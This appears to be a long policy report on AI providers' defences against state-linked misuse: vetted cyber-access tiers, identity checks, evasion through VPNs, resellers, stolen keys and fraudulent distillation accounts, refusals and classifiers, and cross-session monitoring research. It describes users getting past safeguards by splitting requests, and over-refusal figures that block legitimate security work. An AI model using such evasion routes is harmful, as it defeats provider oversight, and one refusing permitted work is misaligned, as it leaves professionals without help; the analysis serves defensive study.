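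A security tester with permission to attack a network can send the same requests as a spy without permission, so a model that refuses the spy will also refuse the tester. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from leading models. Vetting users gives the provider evidence about them that their requests lack.

Anthropic offers fewer restrictions through its Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October 2026. Each tier covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

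| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | What Anthropic looks for | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | Verified identity or business, description of the work | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | Proof of professional testing work, such as accreditation or certified staff | 75 |
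| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Authority to test those systems, and a reason why Red Team Access is not enough | 25 |

For Red Team Access, Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can produce recent evidence of client work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks. It reviews every Specialized Access application in depth with the US government.

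Professional credentials show that a firm does security work, but a government's hacking contractor may also have skilled staff and a registered business. It often matters more who controls the firm and who its clients are. Under an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers the law where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or that a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria are better suited than an ID check to identifying state links, but they depend on what Anthropic can find out about an applicant's clients.

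Government teams can apply for Red Team Access under its application rules, so the programme filters state users by which state they serve and what they do for it. The US government has also influenced access beyond the top tier. It placed export controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved.

### What monitoring remains after approval

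Approval loosens the safeguards but does not remove them. In every tier, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data and requests with a stated malicious purpose. It can also narrow or withdraw access.

Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. The default period for Mythos models is 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic says it logs all human access to the data, does not train new models on it and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Some customers with existing agreements are exempt from retention. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would run automated monitoring on data stored by the customer, so that Anthropic could check for misuse without holding the records itself.

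Honest users give up some privacy in exchange for access. Cursor is a coding tool that offers Claude. Its help page, *Cyber Safeguards*, warns that Privacy Mode switches off for models with reduced cyber safeguards and that Cursor cannot honour a customer's own data retention policy for requests to those models. If a security firm has promised its clients that no outside company will keep their code, it would have to weigh that promise against using the better model.

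### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI vets users through Trusted Access for Cyber, part of its Daybreak defence programme. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* introduced two tiers and a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with OpenAI's main models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. By September, the programme included thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders*.

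Applicants for trusted access may have to describe their organisation, its security expertise and the defensive work they want to do. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists factors in its decisions, including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that individuals must pass a government ID check and other identity checks, and that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of their device. Individuals need a physical security key to sign in, which makes approved accounts harder to take over. Existing individual members who do not comply by 1 October 2026 return to standard access.

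OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that these measures will not prevent all misuse and that they work alongside the company's other safeguards. This is realistic because an applicant can truthfully describe a defensive project and later do something else.

Both companies also let customers get a model's results without using the model directly. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) that the risk is greatest when a user can steer a model directly. Customers of its Claude Security product can have Mythos scan their software and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. OpenAI is putting its cyber models into other security companies' products. These products help defenders who would not qualify for direct access, though customers could still misuse a scanning product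 by submitting code they have no right to examine.

### How much does tiering do about state-linked users?

Anthropic's 2026 threat report found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, which is somewhat encouraging, but Fable only became available in June, late in the period the report covered. Hackers may also have preferred models with weaker safeguards. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that was trying to copy hacking capabilities from American models, gave up on Fable and moved to Opus 4.6 and another company's model because their safeguards were weaker. A provider that protects its newest model may therefore push some users towards its older ones.

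Tiering also does little about work that was never restricted. The Malian consultant and the Iranian units that wanted a new interface for their case files needed good programming help, not expertise in breaking into networks. Such users have no reason to apply for a vetted tier, so the provider never asks them the vetting questions about clients and governments.

### VPNs, resellers and stolen keys

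Excluded users have reached American models in several ways. In the covert propaganda cases Anthropic reported, the operators, who included governments and state media, used VPNs, foreign phone numbers, rotated accounts and outside services that masked their network addresses. A VPN changes the user's apparent country, a foreign number passes the phone check, and switching accounts limits the effect of a ban.

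Resellers do all of this for their customers. A reseller controls many accounts and sells access to them, so the provider sees the reseller's details and not the buyer's. Many customers may be programmers in China who want a better coding tool. Their requests are mixed with everyone else's, which makes a state-linked buyer somewhat harder to identify. Banning the reseller also cuts off people who have done nothing harmful.

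Some state-linked users seem to have reached Claude without knowing it. Anthropic found that the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One Moonshot user, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person. Engineers using DeepSeek were building a case management system for a Chinese city's police. Identity checks at sign-up could not have stopped these users, because they never tried to open an account with Anthropic.

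GTG-50021, a criminal group rather than a state-linked one, exploited this demand. Its Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking members advertised cheap access to Claude but sent their customers' requests to a different model. They also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers.

A stolen API key hides its user more completely than a false account does, because the activity appears to come from the key's real owner. The thief benefits from every ownership and identity check the owner has passed, and the owner may be a well-known company in a permitted country. Suspending the key may interrupt the owner's business. To detect the theft, the provider has to monitor the account after sign-up and recognise activity that is unusual for the owner.

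The clearest examples of stolen keys being used involve people who were not working for a state. GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. Anthropic said the keys came from its customers' systems, not its own. Customers often expose keys by accident in public code or mobile apps. State hackers could steal or buy keys in the same way, but these cases do not show how often they do.

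### The network attributed to Alibaba

The largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has measured also relied on fraudulent accounts. Distillation means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities, so the purpose was not hacking or surveillance. Anthropic attributed the campaign to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba and counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

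That is at most about 850 exchanges per account per day. If an exchange is one request and its answer, a busy programmer with a coding agent could produce a similar number. Usage may have varied widely between accounts, but at this average rate each one might have looked plausible by itself.

Bans did not end the campaign quickly. Anthropic removed a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and the operators soon moved their traffic to a second. Just Security described an earlier case in which one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. Moonshot's network had 5,380 accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan.

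In a joint advisory, US security agencies also accused Alibaba and five other Chinese companies of distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The government could have known about them without directing them, so this is not good evidence that the network was a state operation.

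It does show how weak sign-up checks can be against a well-funded organisation. Copying a model takes millions of answers, whereas spying may take only a few accounts. The two Iranian units that built tools for profiling people had 16 accounts between them. Requiring a separate identity document for each account would make a network of thousands far more expensive, but a small government team could use its own staff's documents.

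### Why vetted organisations and vendors become targets

Restricting a powerful model makes the accounts that can use it more valuable. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and members of trusted access programmes. Vendors are especially attractive targets because they may hold keys for several providers.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal with no reported link to a state, broke into an AI vendor's automated testing system, took the vendor's keys for several AI providers, and used them in further attacks. A later campaign targeted about thirty AI companies in four days. The actor tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed.

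Another group had already gained access to a restricted model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, to selected organisations for defensive work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day. One of them was a third-party contractor, which helped them get in, according to Fortune (2026). Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026) noted that Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

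The contractor's role matters because vetting an organisation does not vet everyone who can reach its accounts. For the two higher tiers of its programme, Anthropic now requires applicants to confirm that they carry out background checks, control the devices their staff use and limit outgoing network traffic. The Defense Access tier has fewer requirements, even though it includes Mythos models and has no default limit on users. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in for this tier and stop allowing API keys. Until then, keys must expire within seven days. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen key, but a dishonest employee with a valid login could still misuse the account.

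### Are identity checks fair?

One objection, on privacy grounds, is that people should not have to hand over a passport to use a general-purpose tool. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users worried about how Anthropic might store and use their data. Anthropic replies that Persona holds the ID images, that it does not train models on them and that it asks only for what it needs. Anthropic staff can still view the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, and the company will disclose data when the law requires. The limits on data use are reasonable, but they may not reassure a journalist or activist who worries about governments identifying them.

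Users also need to know when they might face an identity check. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* pointed out that Anthropic had not specified which uses would trigger one. A provider has some reason to be vague, since a full list would tell banned users what to avoid, but honest customers then cannot plan for a check.

Checks can fail for people who have done nothing wrong. Alenezi, who claimed to be a certified bug bounty hunter (someone companies pay to report flaws), wrote in the OpenAI user forum post *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* that their ID and passport checks kept failing. Another applicant wrote in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that they passed the ID check but were still refused, and that support staff could neither explain the refusal nor refer it to anyone else. Two complaints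 don't establish how common such failures are, but they show why an appeal needs to reach someone who can see why the applicant was refused. Anthropic allows repeated attempts at its ID check, and rejected applicants to its cyber programme can reapply after seven days.

A broader concern is that vetting favours large, well-connected organisations. When Anthropic first released Mythos Preview, it chose about 40 companies and other institutions, and a small hospital had little chance of being chosen. OpenAI's *Daybreak* argues that advanced defensive capabilities should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few". Both companies have since widened access. Anthropic accepts individual researchers for Defense Access and has promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, while OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits to states and utilities after attacks on US water systems.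 These offers reduce costs and widen access to basic defensive work, but they do not change the US government's role in Specialized Access, which a foreign electricity company might reasonably dislike.

The case for identity checks is strongest where a model could do serious damage if misused, or where an account already shows signs of resale or fraud. It is much weaker for everyday programming. A universal passport check would burden every honest user, and a police unit or weapons institute could still have an employee sign up with a genuine ID.

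## What can refusals and filters stop when a request looks ordinary?

Even after a state-linked user has an account, the provider can still stop individual requests. The model may refuse because its developer trained it to, or a classifier may flag or block the exchange. Both safeguards rely mainly on the request's text, so they work best when the text reveals the user's purpose.

### How a model refuses

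A model produces a refusal in the same way as any other answer, as text that its training has made likely after the text it has just read. A coding agent reads files and command results as well as the user's instruction, and all of these can affect whether it does the work, does part of it or declines.

Developers teach a model which requests to accept by showing it examples and rewarding the responses they want. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company did this for Astra, a model it released in September 2026. OpenAI set a policy on which hacking work the model may do, and trained it partly on simulated agent tasks based on real customer activity. OpenAI wanted Astra to act safely as well as answer safely. An agent can run a harmful command and then end with an innocent message.

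OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a stricter policy that the company can turn on for accounts it considers higher risk. Under that policy, Astra refuses most of the "dual-use" work it would do for other customers, meaning work that could help either an attacker or a defender.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test using jailbreaks that asked for hacking help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The comparison favours Astra because the prompts came from AI attackers that OpenAI had instructed to defeat its earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style. But every prompt asked for something OpenAI prohibits, so the results are weak evidence of how Astra would respond to a spy who asks for something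 OpenAI allows.

A model can also score well on such a test by refusing too much. OpenAI warned that some of the good jailbreak results for GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model also refuses honest users.

### How classifiers check the work

Classifiers can catch some of what a model fails to refuse. OpenAI's system for Astra scans every conversation. A fast classifier flags content about hacking or biological and chemical threats and passes it to another AI model called a safety reasoner. The safety reasoner classifies the response using OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For users without vetted access, the system also restricts some work that could be legitimate, such as using agents to search for software flaws on a large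 scale.

For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. When a pattern in them suggests that the model is about to write something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then blocks the rest of the answer if the content is harmful and resumes sending it if not. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train a new classifier for each one.

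A provider can respond to a classifier's flag without blocking the request. It could pass the request to a weaker model, so the user gets an answer but not the best one available. It could also let the work continue and keep the flag for its investigators. Such flags did not stop GTG-17002 from building software to suppress air defences, but they helped Anthropic work out who the user was.

Filters can also miss misuse that falls outside the topics they cover. A filter for hacking and for biological and chemical threats would probably have missed most of the work on Mali's phone surveillance platform. OpenAI designed Astra's hacking safeguards around disasters such as self-spreading attacks on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure and multibillion-dollar intrusions into the financial system. OpenAI may check for other kinds of misuse elsewhere, but improving a security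 service's database is very different from any of these scenarios. Anthropic recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, which are more relevant to cases like the missile project in Yemen.

Astra also has a "misalignment monitor", which checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that an agent is exceeding the user's instructions. It can pause or end a conversation, though sometimes only after the agent has done harm. The monitor is of limited use against spies, because an agent that hacks a ministry on the user's orders is not exceeding its instructions.

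### When the attacker and the defender send the same text

Suppose a user pastes in the public notes for a software update and asks which older versions contain the flaw that the update fixes. A hospital's IT manager needs the answer to decide which computers to update first, but an attacker could send the same request and use the same correct answer to decide which organisations to target.

A check based only on those words must treat the two people alike. Blocking the question denies the hospital useful help, while allowing it lets the attacker's request through too. Adjusting the filter's strictness or using a more accurate classifier would not help, because the text contains nothing that distinguishes one person from the other. Reading the model's activations doesn't solve the problem either, since the model computes them from the same text.

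To treat the two people differently, the provider needs more information, which might come from vetting the user or from activity in other sessions. For example, OpenAI applies a stricter policy to higher-risk accounts, so the same question can get a different response depending on who asks it. But OpenAI must already have some reason to suspect the account, so a government programmer with a clean record would get the standard policy.

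This limit is less severe for coding agents, because they send much more than the user's question. If the hospital's agent had read a list of the hospital's own computers and the attacker's agent had read a list of foreign embassies, the two requests would contain different text. A classifier could in principle detect the difference, although a list of embassies would not prove an attack, since a security company might have an embassy as a client.

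GTG-34007, the pair of Iranian units that profiled citizens, asked Claude for a new web interface, which is an ordinary programming request. But they also gave Claude the source code for Arman, the system with fields for people's beliefs and criminal records. If those fields appeared in the code, Claude had evidence of the system's purpose that the same request from a shop or an insurer would not have contained. Some of the help that state-linked users received was therefore probably avoidable, even where the request looked ordinary.

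### What Claude refused and what it did

Anthropic published some information about refusals in its September 2026 report, including cases in which its safeguards failed. The table covers the main cases that were, or may have been, linked to states.

| Case | What the safeguards stopped | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-30006, Iran | Nine in ten openly malicious requests | Parts of the project once the actor had split it up |
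| GTG-34007, Iran | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Many requests for surveillance software |
| GTG-14021, China | One user's request for a report on suppressing unrest, at first | Guidance naming ten people for "control", and another user's work over many sessions |
| GTG-14010, China | Several requests for covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas | Profiling and recruitment aimed at Uyghurs in Syria |
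| GTG-87001, Yemen | Many requests for weapons work | Help with guidance software |

The only refusal rate in the table comes from GTG-30006. It is unclear whether Anthropic meant that the actor made exactly ten openly malicious requests or that Claude refused about 90 percent of a larger number. If there were only ten, the result would be consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 55 percent to more than 99 percent.

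Claude refused most of GTG-30006's openly malicious requests, but the actor still used it to build and test phishing pages and malware for spying on people in Iran. The actor worked through free accounts in 16 single-person organisations. Some of the pages imitated tools for getting around censorship, so the likely victims included people trying to avoid government controls. The refusals may have slowed the project. Refusals seemed to hold back volunteers in RAND's trial of simulated attacks, but Anthropic did not estimate how much time GTG-30006 lost.

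The split in GTG-34007 between profiling and software is roughly what one would expect from a safeguard that judges text, because a request to profile a named critic reveals misuse in a way that a request to fix a database does not. But Claude also helped the units build some tools that few honest programmers need, such as the phishing page and the bot for mass-reporting Telegram accounts. Whether Claude should have recognised these tools depends on the wording of the units' requests, which Anthropic did not publish.

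The Chinese cases are harder to excuse. In GTG-14021, Claude refused to help with one user's report but later assigned ten private citizens to categories such as close monitoring. Another user in the group received help over many sessions without intervention. Anthropic did not say which user this was, but the local state security bureau had written a prompt asking Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state, which was clearly not a request for routine office software. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had not performed uniformly and said it was using the findings to train its models and develop new safeguards.

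GTG-14010 also involved requests with an obvious purpose. Anthropic described the operation as aligned with the Chinese government, and judged with low confidence that the user was a contractor for state security. The user did not know Arabic but wanted to recruit people in Syria who could report on Uyghur military units. Claude declined several of the most severe requests, but this did not stop the operation. Claude still helped to profile possible recruits, wrote messages in the local dialect and translated their replies as they came in.

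A refusal applies to a single response. It does not close the account, and the model may have no record of it in a new session. The provider has to track refusals itself if it wants them to count against the user later.

The record also mixes two kinds of failure that need different remedies. Better training should help when a user openly asks for a list of people to suppress, but it will do much less when the request has the same text as a legitimate customer's. Anthropic could make its next report more useful by publishing the number of requests in each group separately, without revealing what the users wrote.

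### Why did Anthropic find no hacking on Fable or Mythos?

Anthropic noted that the safeguards on Fable and Mythos greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful hacking tasks. That may be part of why Anthropic found no malicious hacking on either model, and it fits with Zhipu's staff deciding to switch to less protected models.

But safeguards that block attacks should leave a record of blocked attempts. If Anthropic found no malicious activity, either few hackers tried these models or its monitoring missed those who did. It may instead have counted only successful attempts, but its wording is unclear on this.

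None of the surveillance or weapons cases involved Fable or Mythos either, and the only case in the report that did was one of distillation. A hacking filter would not have interfered with the Malian consultant's database work or the Chinese police unit's daily reports. If such users were also absent from Fable, something other than its hacking safeguards probably kept them away.

Timing is a likely reason, since the surveillance operations that Anthropic described took place between January and July 2026, and Fable only became available in June. Someone halfway through a large project has little reason to change models if the old one is working. Mythos was open only to selected users, so restricted access partly explains the absence of hacking there, regardless of what its filters would have blocked.

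Cost may have mattered too, at least for GTG-30006, which was using free accounts. Hackers with stolen API keys don't pay for what they use, so their choice of model would help separate cost from the other explanations. The hacktivist GTG-50029 ran a whole campaign on stolen keys, but that was in the spring, before Fable was available.

Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. An agent that attacks dozens of networks leaves a lot of evidence, so a campaign that large on Fable would probably have attracted attention, but quieter misuse might not have. The finding is therefore better evidence about obvious hacking than about other state-linked work.

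Timing and restricted access probably explain much of the result, and the safeguards probably explain some of the rest. To measure the safeguards' effect, Anthropic would need to compare models over the same months, count both banned accounts and blocked attempts, and adjust for how many people used each model. A comparison of Fable with Opus from September 2026 onwards would be much more informative than the current one.

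### The cost to security professionals

Strict blocking is hardest on security professionals. They often need to write a proof of concept, a small program that confirms a flaw can be exploited, to decide which reported flaws to repair first. Many also do red-teaming, or authorised attacks on a company's systems.

OpenAI measured how much its standard safeguards restrict this work by comparing how often its models completed a set of tasks under ordinary access and under Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders.

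| Model and access | Proof-of-concept tasks completed | Red-teaming tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 90% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary access | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue | 92% | 76.9% |

Astra completed about one in forty of the proof-of-concept tasks with ordinary access and more than nine in ten with Daybreak Blue. The model was clearly capable of the work, so the safeguards must account for most of the difference. Daybreak Blue also raised completion to 100 percent for finding, analysing and repairing flaws. Even vetted users remained restricted in other areas. In a separate test of arbitrary hacking requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of the tasks.

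These are the closest published figures to an over-blocking rate, but they do not show how often honest customers get blocked. OpenAI chose tasks from areas it restricts, and most programmers rarely need a proof of concept. To measure the burden on customers, OpenAI would have to sample real requests, identify the legitimate ones and report how many its safeguards stopped. Identifying legitimate requests would be difficult for the same reason that blocking is difficult, because the text does not always show whether a request is legitimate.

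OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some long-running agent tasks and some with no obvious connection to security. It expected more disruption at launch than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their systems.

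OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. This overall improvement can coexist with hacking restrictions that affect a smaller group of people more heavily. A typical customer may get fewer refusals with Astra, even though a penetration tester without vetted access can do almost none of their work with it.

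An outside test in biology shows the trade-off more clearly because it measured both sides. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sorted requests into harmful and benign and tested how OpenAI's safeguards handled them. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of benign requests allowed fell from 99 percent to 95.3 percent. A similar test for hacking would be valuable, but it would need to include identical requests from people with different purposes.

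Strict blocking probably makes it harder for unvetted attackers to develop exploits with Astra, but a small security firm would notice the restrictions much more than a state-linked team that wants a case-management system would.

### The November 2026 release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it improved its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had delayed some launches.

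Amodei announced two decisions in the same essay, a pause in general releases and a delay in training, and several reports covered them together. Johnson's article describes a six-week delay to a model's release, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Anthropic was delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks. No specific incident prompted that delay. Eadicicco (2026) covered the release pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei tied the end of that pause to better classifiers and gave no date for it.

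A more capable model needs better classifiers even if people misuse it no more often, because each harmful request that gets through gives the attacker more powerful help. Amodei (2026) argues more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how they are tested. Delaying products is expensive, so the pause is fairly good evidence that Anthropic considered the weakness serious.

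In his explanation, Amodei does not specify what was wrong with the classifiers. They may have missed too many attacks, blocked too many honest users or performed poorly in a field that has little to do with state-linked hacking, such as biology. Better classifiers could help Anthropic catch more jailbreaks and openly harmful requests, and perhaps notice more of the evidence in an agent's files, but they could not distinguish between two users who send identical text.

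The pause also applies only to new models, so it does not withdraw the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that state-linked users had already used for hacking, surveillance and weapons work.

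## How can providers detect an operation spread over many sessions and accounts?

Some projects look suspicious only when someone reads many requests together. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a user, GTG-27006, who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The user had Claude look up suppliers, compare prices and draft requests for quotes, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic noted that each of these requests seemed mundane. But the user also had Claude write briefings for their director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

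Providers use automated tools and human investigators to look for links between sessions and accounts. They publish little about how often these methods succeed, so most of the available test results come from research on simulated misuse.

### Flags and summaries

A provider can count how often its classifiers flag each user and investigate the users with the most flags. This works poorly for ordinary-looking requests, because there may be no flags to count.

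Counting hacking techniques does not help much either. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts and found only a weak correlation (0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match) between the number of techniques an account used and its risk score. Lateral movement was a better sign. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This seems partly circular, because the scoring gives extra weight to such techniques. Anthropic is now developing signals based on how an agent works, such as whether it carries out many steps without a person, and a check on one request would miss most of these signals.

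Another approach is to have a language model read everything a user has done. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website could be testing the site or using software to click on advertisements fraudulently for money. The provider could tell which only from the overall pattern of clicks.

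The system first condenses each exchange, which can be as long as a book, into a summary of a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that models process). The summary covers what the user seems to want and any effects outside the conversation. A model then reads hundreds of summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report includes a harm rating and cites the supporting exchanges. If a member of Anthropic's Safeguards team agrees that the report suggests a violation, they read those exchanges and a random sample of others.

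Staff judged 96 percent of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough and 98 percent complete enough. These figures do not measure how many harmful users the system catches. Sumers and colleagues compared the system's ratings with reviewers' judgements but did not publish the results. Apart from testers' attempts, the worst misuse they had seen by then was advertising spam on online marketplaces, so their experience provides little evidence about spies.

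With this approach, nobody has to predict every kind of misuse. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, for example, although its instructions did not mention them. That flexibility could also help detect surveillance software. But the final report can only draw on what the summaries keep. A database field for a person's religion might not seem worth mentioning until a later session shows that the customer is a police force. A summary of what the user wants may also repeat the user's pretext.

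### Adding up one user's work

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) object to condensed histories for a similar reason: nobody knows in advance which harmless-looking piece will matter later. Their detector uses a checklist instead. Experts divide a harmful project into components, such as a page that captures passwords and code that sends emails. A language model checks each session's output for these components, and the detector adds any matches to a running list for that user. It flags the user once the list covers enough of a project. A pretext makes less difference because the detector relies on the session's output rather than the user's explanation.

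Isak and Dressman tested three detectors on 336 simulated scenarios. A detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6 percent of the attacks. One that picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history caught 72 percent, and Magnet, which uses a checklist, caught 75 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions, and the checklist helped catch only about five more attacks.

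The tests covered two kinds of project, phishing kits and home-made incendiary devices. Magnet can find only projects that an expert has already divided into components. Surveillance software would be a harder test. A case-management system like Iran's Arman needs a login page, a search function and a database of personal records, and a checklist of those components would also flag an insurer's claims system, which needs all three.

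Magnet also assumes that each user keeps a single identity. GTG-30006, the Iranian actor who built phishing pages and malware, used free accounts in 16 organisations. Tracking each account separately would have produced several short lists, perhaps none long enough to trigger a flag.

### Connecting different accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to detect attacks spread over many accounts by grouping similar activity. The system gives each request a suspicion score and converts its text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Similar requests have similar embeddings, so the system can group them even when they come from different accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious parts together and decides whether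 they belong to the same attack.

The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns, each divided among several accounts, in ordinary traffic from coding agents and web chats. They compared their system with a standard monitor that reads one conversation at a time.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
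| 10 | Grouping | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The system also caught campaigns earlier and caused almost no extra delay for about 99 percent of traffic. However, the researchers counted a campaign as caught if the system blocked any harmful request in it, so the results do not show how many of the accounts it would have found.

Grouping works only if an operation's requests resemble each other. An espionage operation might use one account to repair a web server and another to translate stolen documents, and those requests would probably end up in different groups. But real users often repeat themselves. The user behind GTG-84002, an influence operation that Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, gave Claude the same file of instructions in hundreds of sessions. In the Chinese religious-affairs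 case, GTG-14020, users had Claude write reports from the same internal templates. A provider could find such repeated text with a search much simpler than grouping.

Accounts may also share technical details. Anthropic connected a second set of accounts to GTG-14022, the probable Chinese government contractor, through shared infrastructure. Two of the three cases in GTG-14021 shared a commercial VPN exit, the server through which a VPN's traffic reaches the wider internet. A shared exit is weak evidence by itself because the VPN's other customers can use the same server.

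Links through resellers are even easier to misread. Anthropic traced one account's logins to proxy servers that a banned network of accounts had also used, but the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some of the fraudulent accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese companies. In both cases, the shared infrastructure identified the supplier of the accounts rather than the people using them.

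The content of the work can be a better guide. For example, both Iranian units in GTG-34007 built software for Arman, which few people outside the Iranian government would have a reason to do.

### When to raise a flag

A monitor may detect an attack too late to prevent it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on simulated agent sessions and recorded when each first raised a flag. When the work was split up, most configurations flagged 78 to 96 percent of the harmful sessions when allowed to flag up to 10 percent of the harmless ones. But only 14 to 50 percent of the harmful sessions got their first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the user's goal. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often during preparation that had not directly caused harm.

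Early flags are a serious problem if they automatically block users, whose work may be innocent, but less of a problem if they only put an account on a list for an investigator. An early flag would be ideal for surveillance software, because most of the harm comes after the programmer has finished.

The monitors also flagged sessions in which the agent had refused to take the first harmful step. Most of the models Pramod and colleagues tested flagged 28 to 48 percent of such sessions, and the paper counts these flags as errors because no harm followed. Counting them as errors is reasonable for a system that interrupts sessions, but an investigator might want to know about the refusal, because the user may split the harmful request into smaller pieces and try again.

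### Why most flags can be wrong

State-linked users are probably a tiny share of a provider's customers, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag other people. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged account is state-linked:

P(S | F) = P(F | S) × P(S) / [P(F | S) × P(S) + P(F | N) × P(N)]

S means that an account is state-linked, N that it is not, and F that the detector flags it. P(F | S) is the probability that the detector flags a state-linked account, and P(S) is the share of all accounts that are state-linked.

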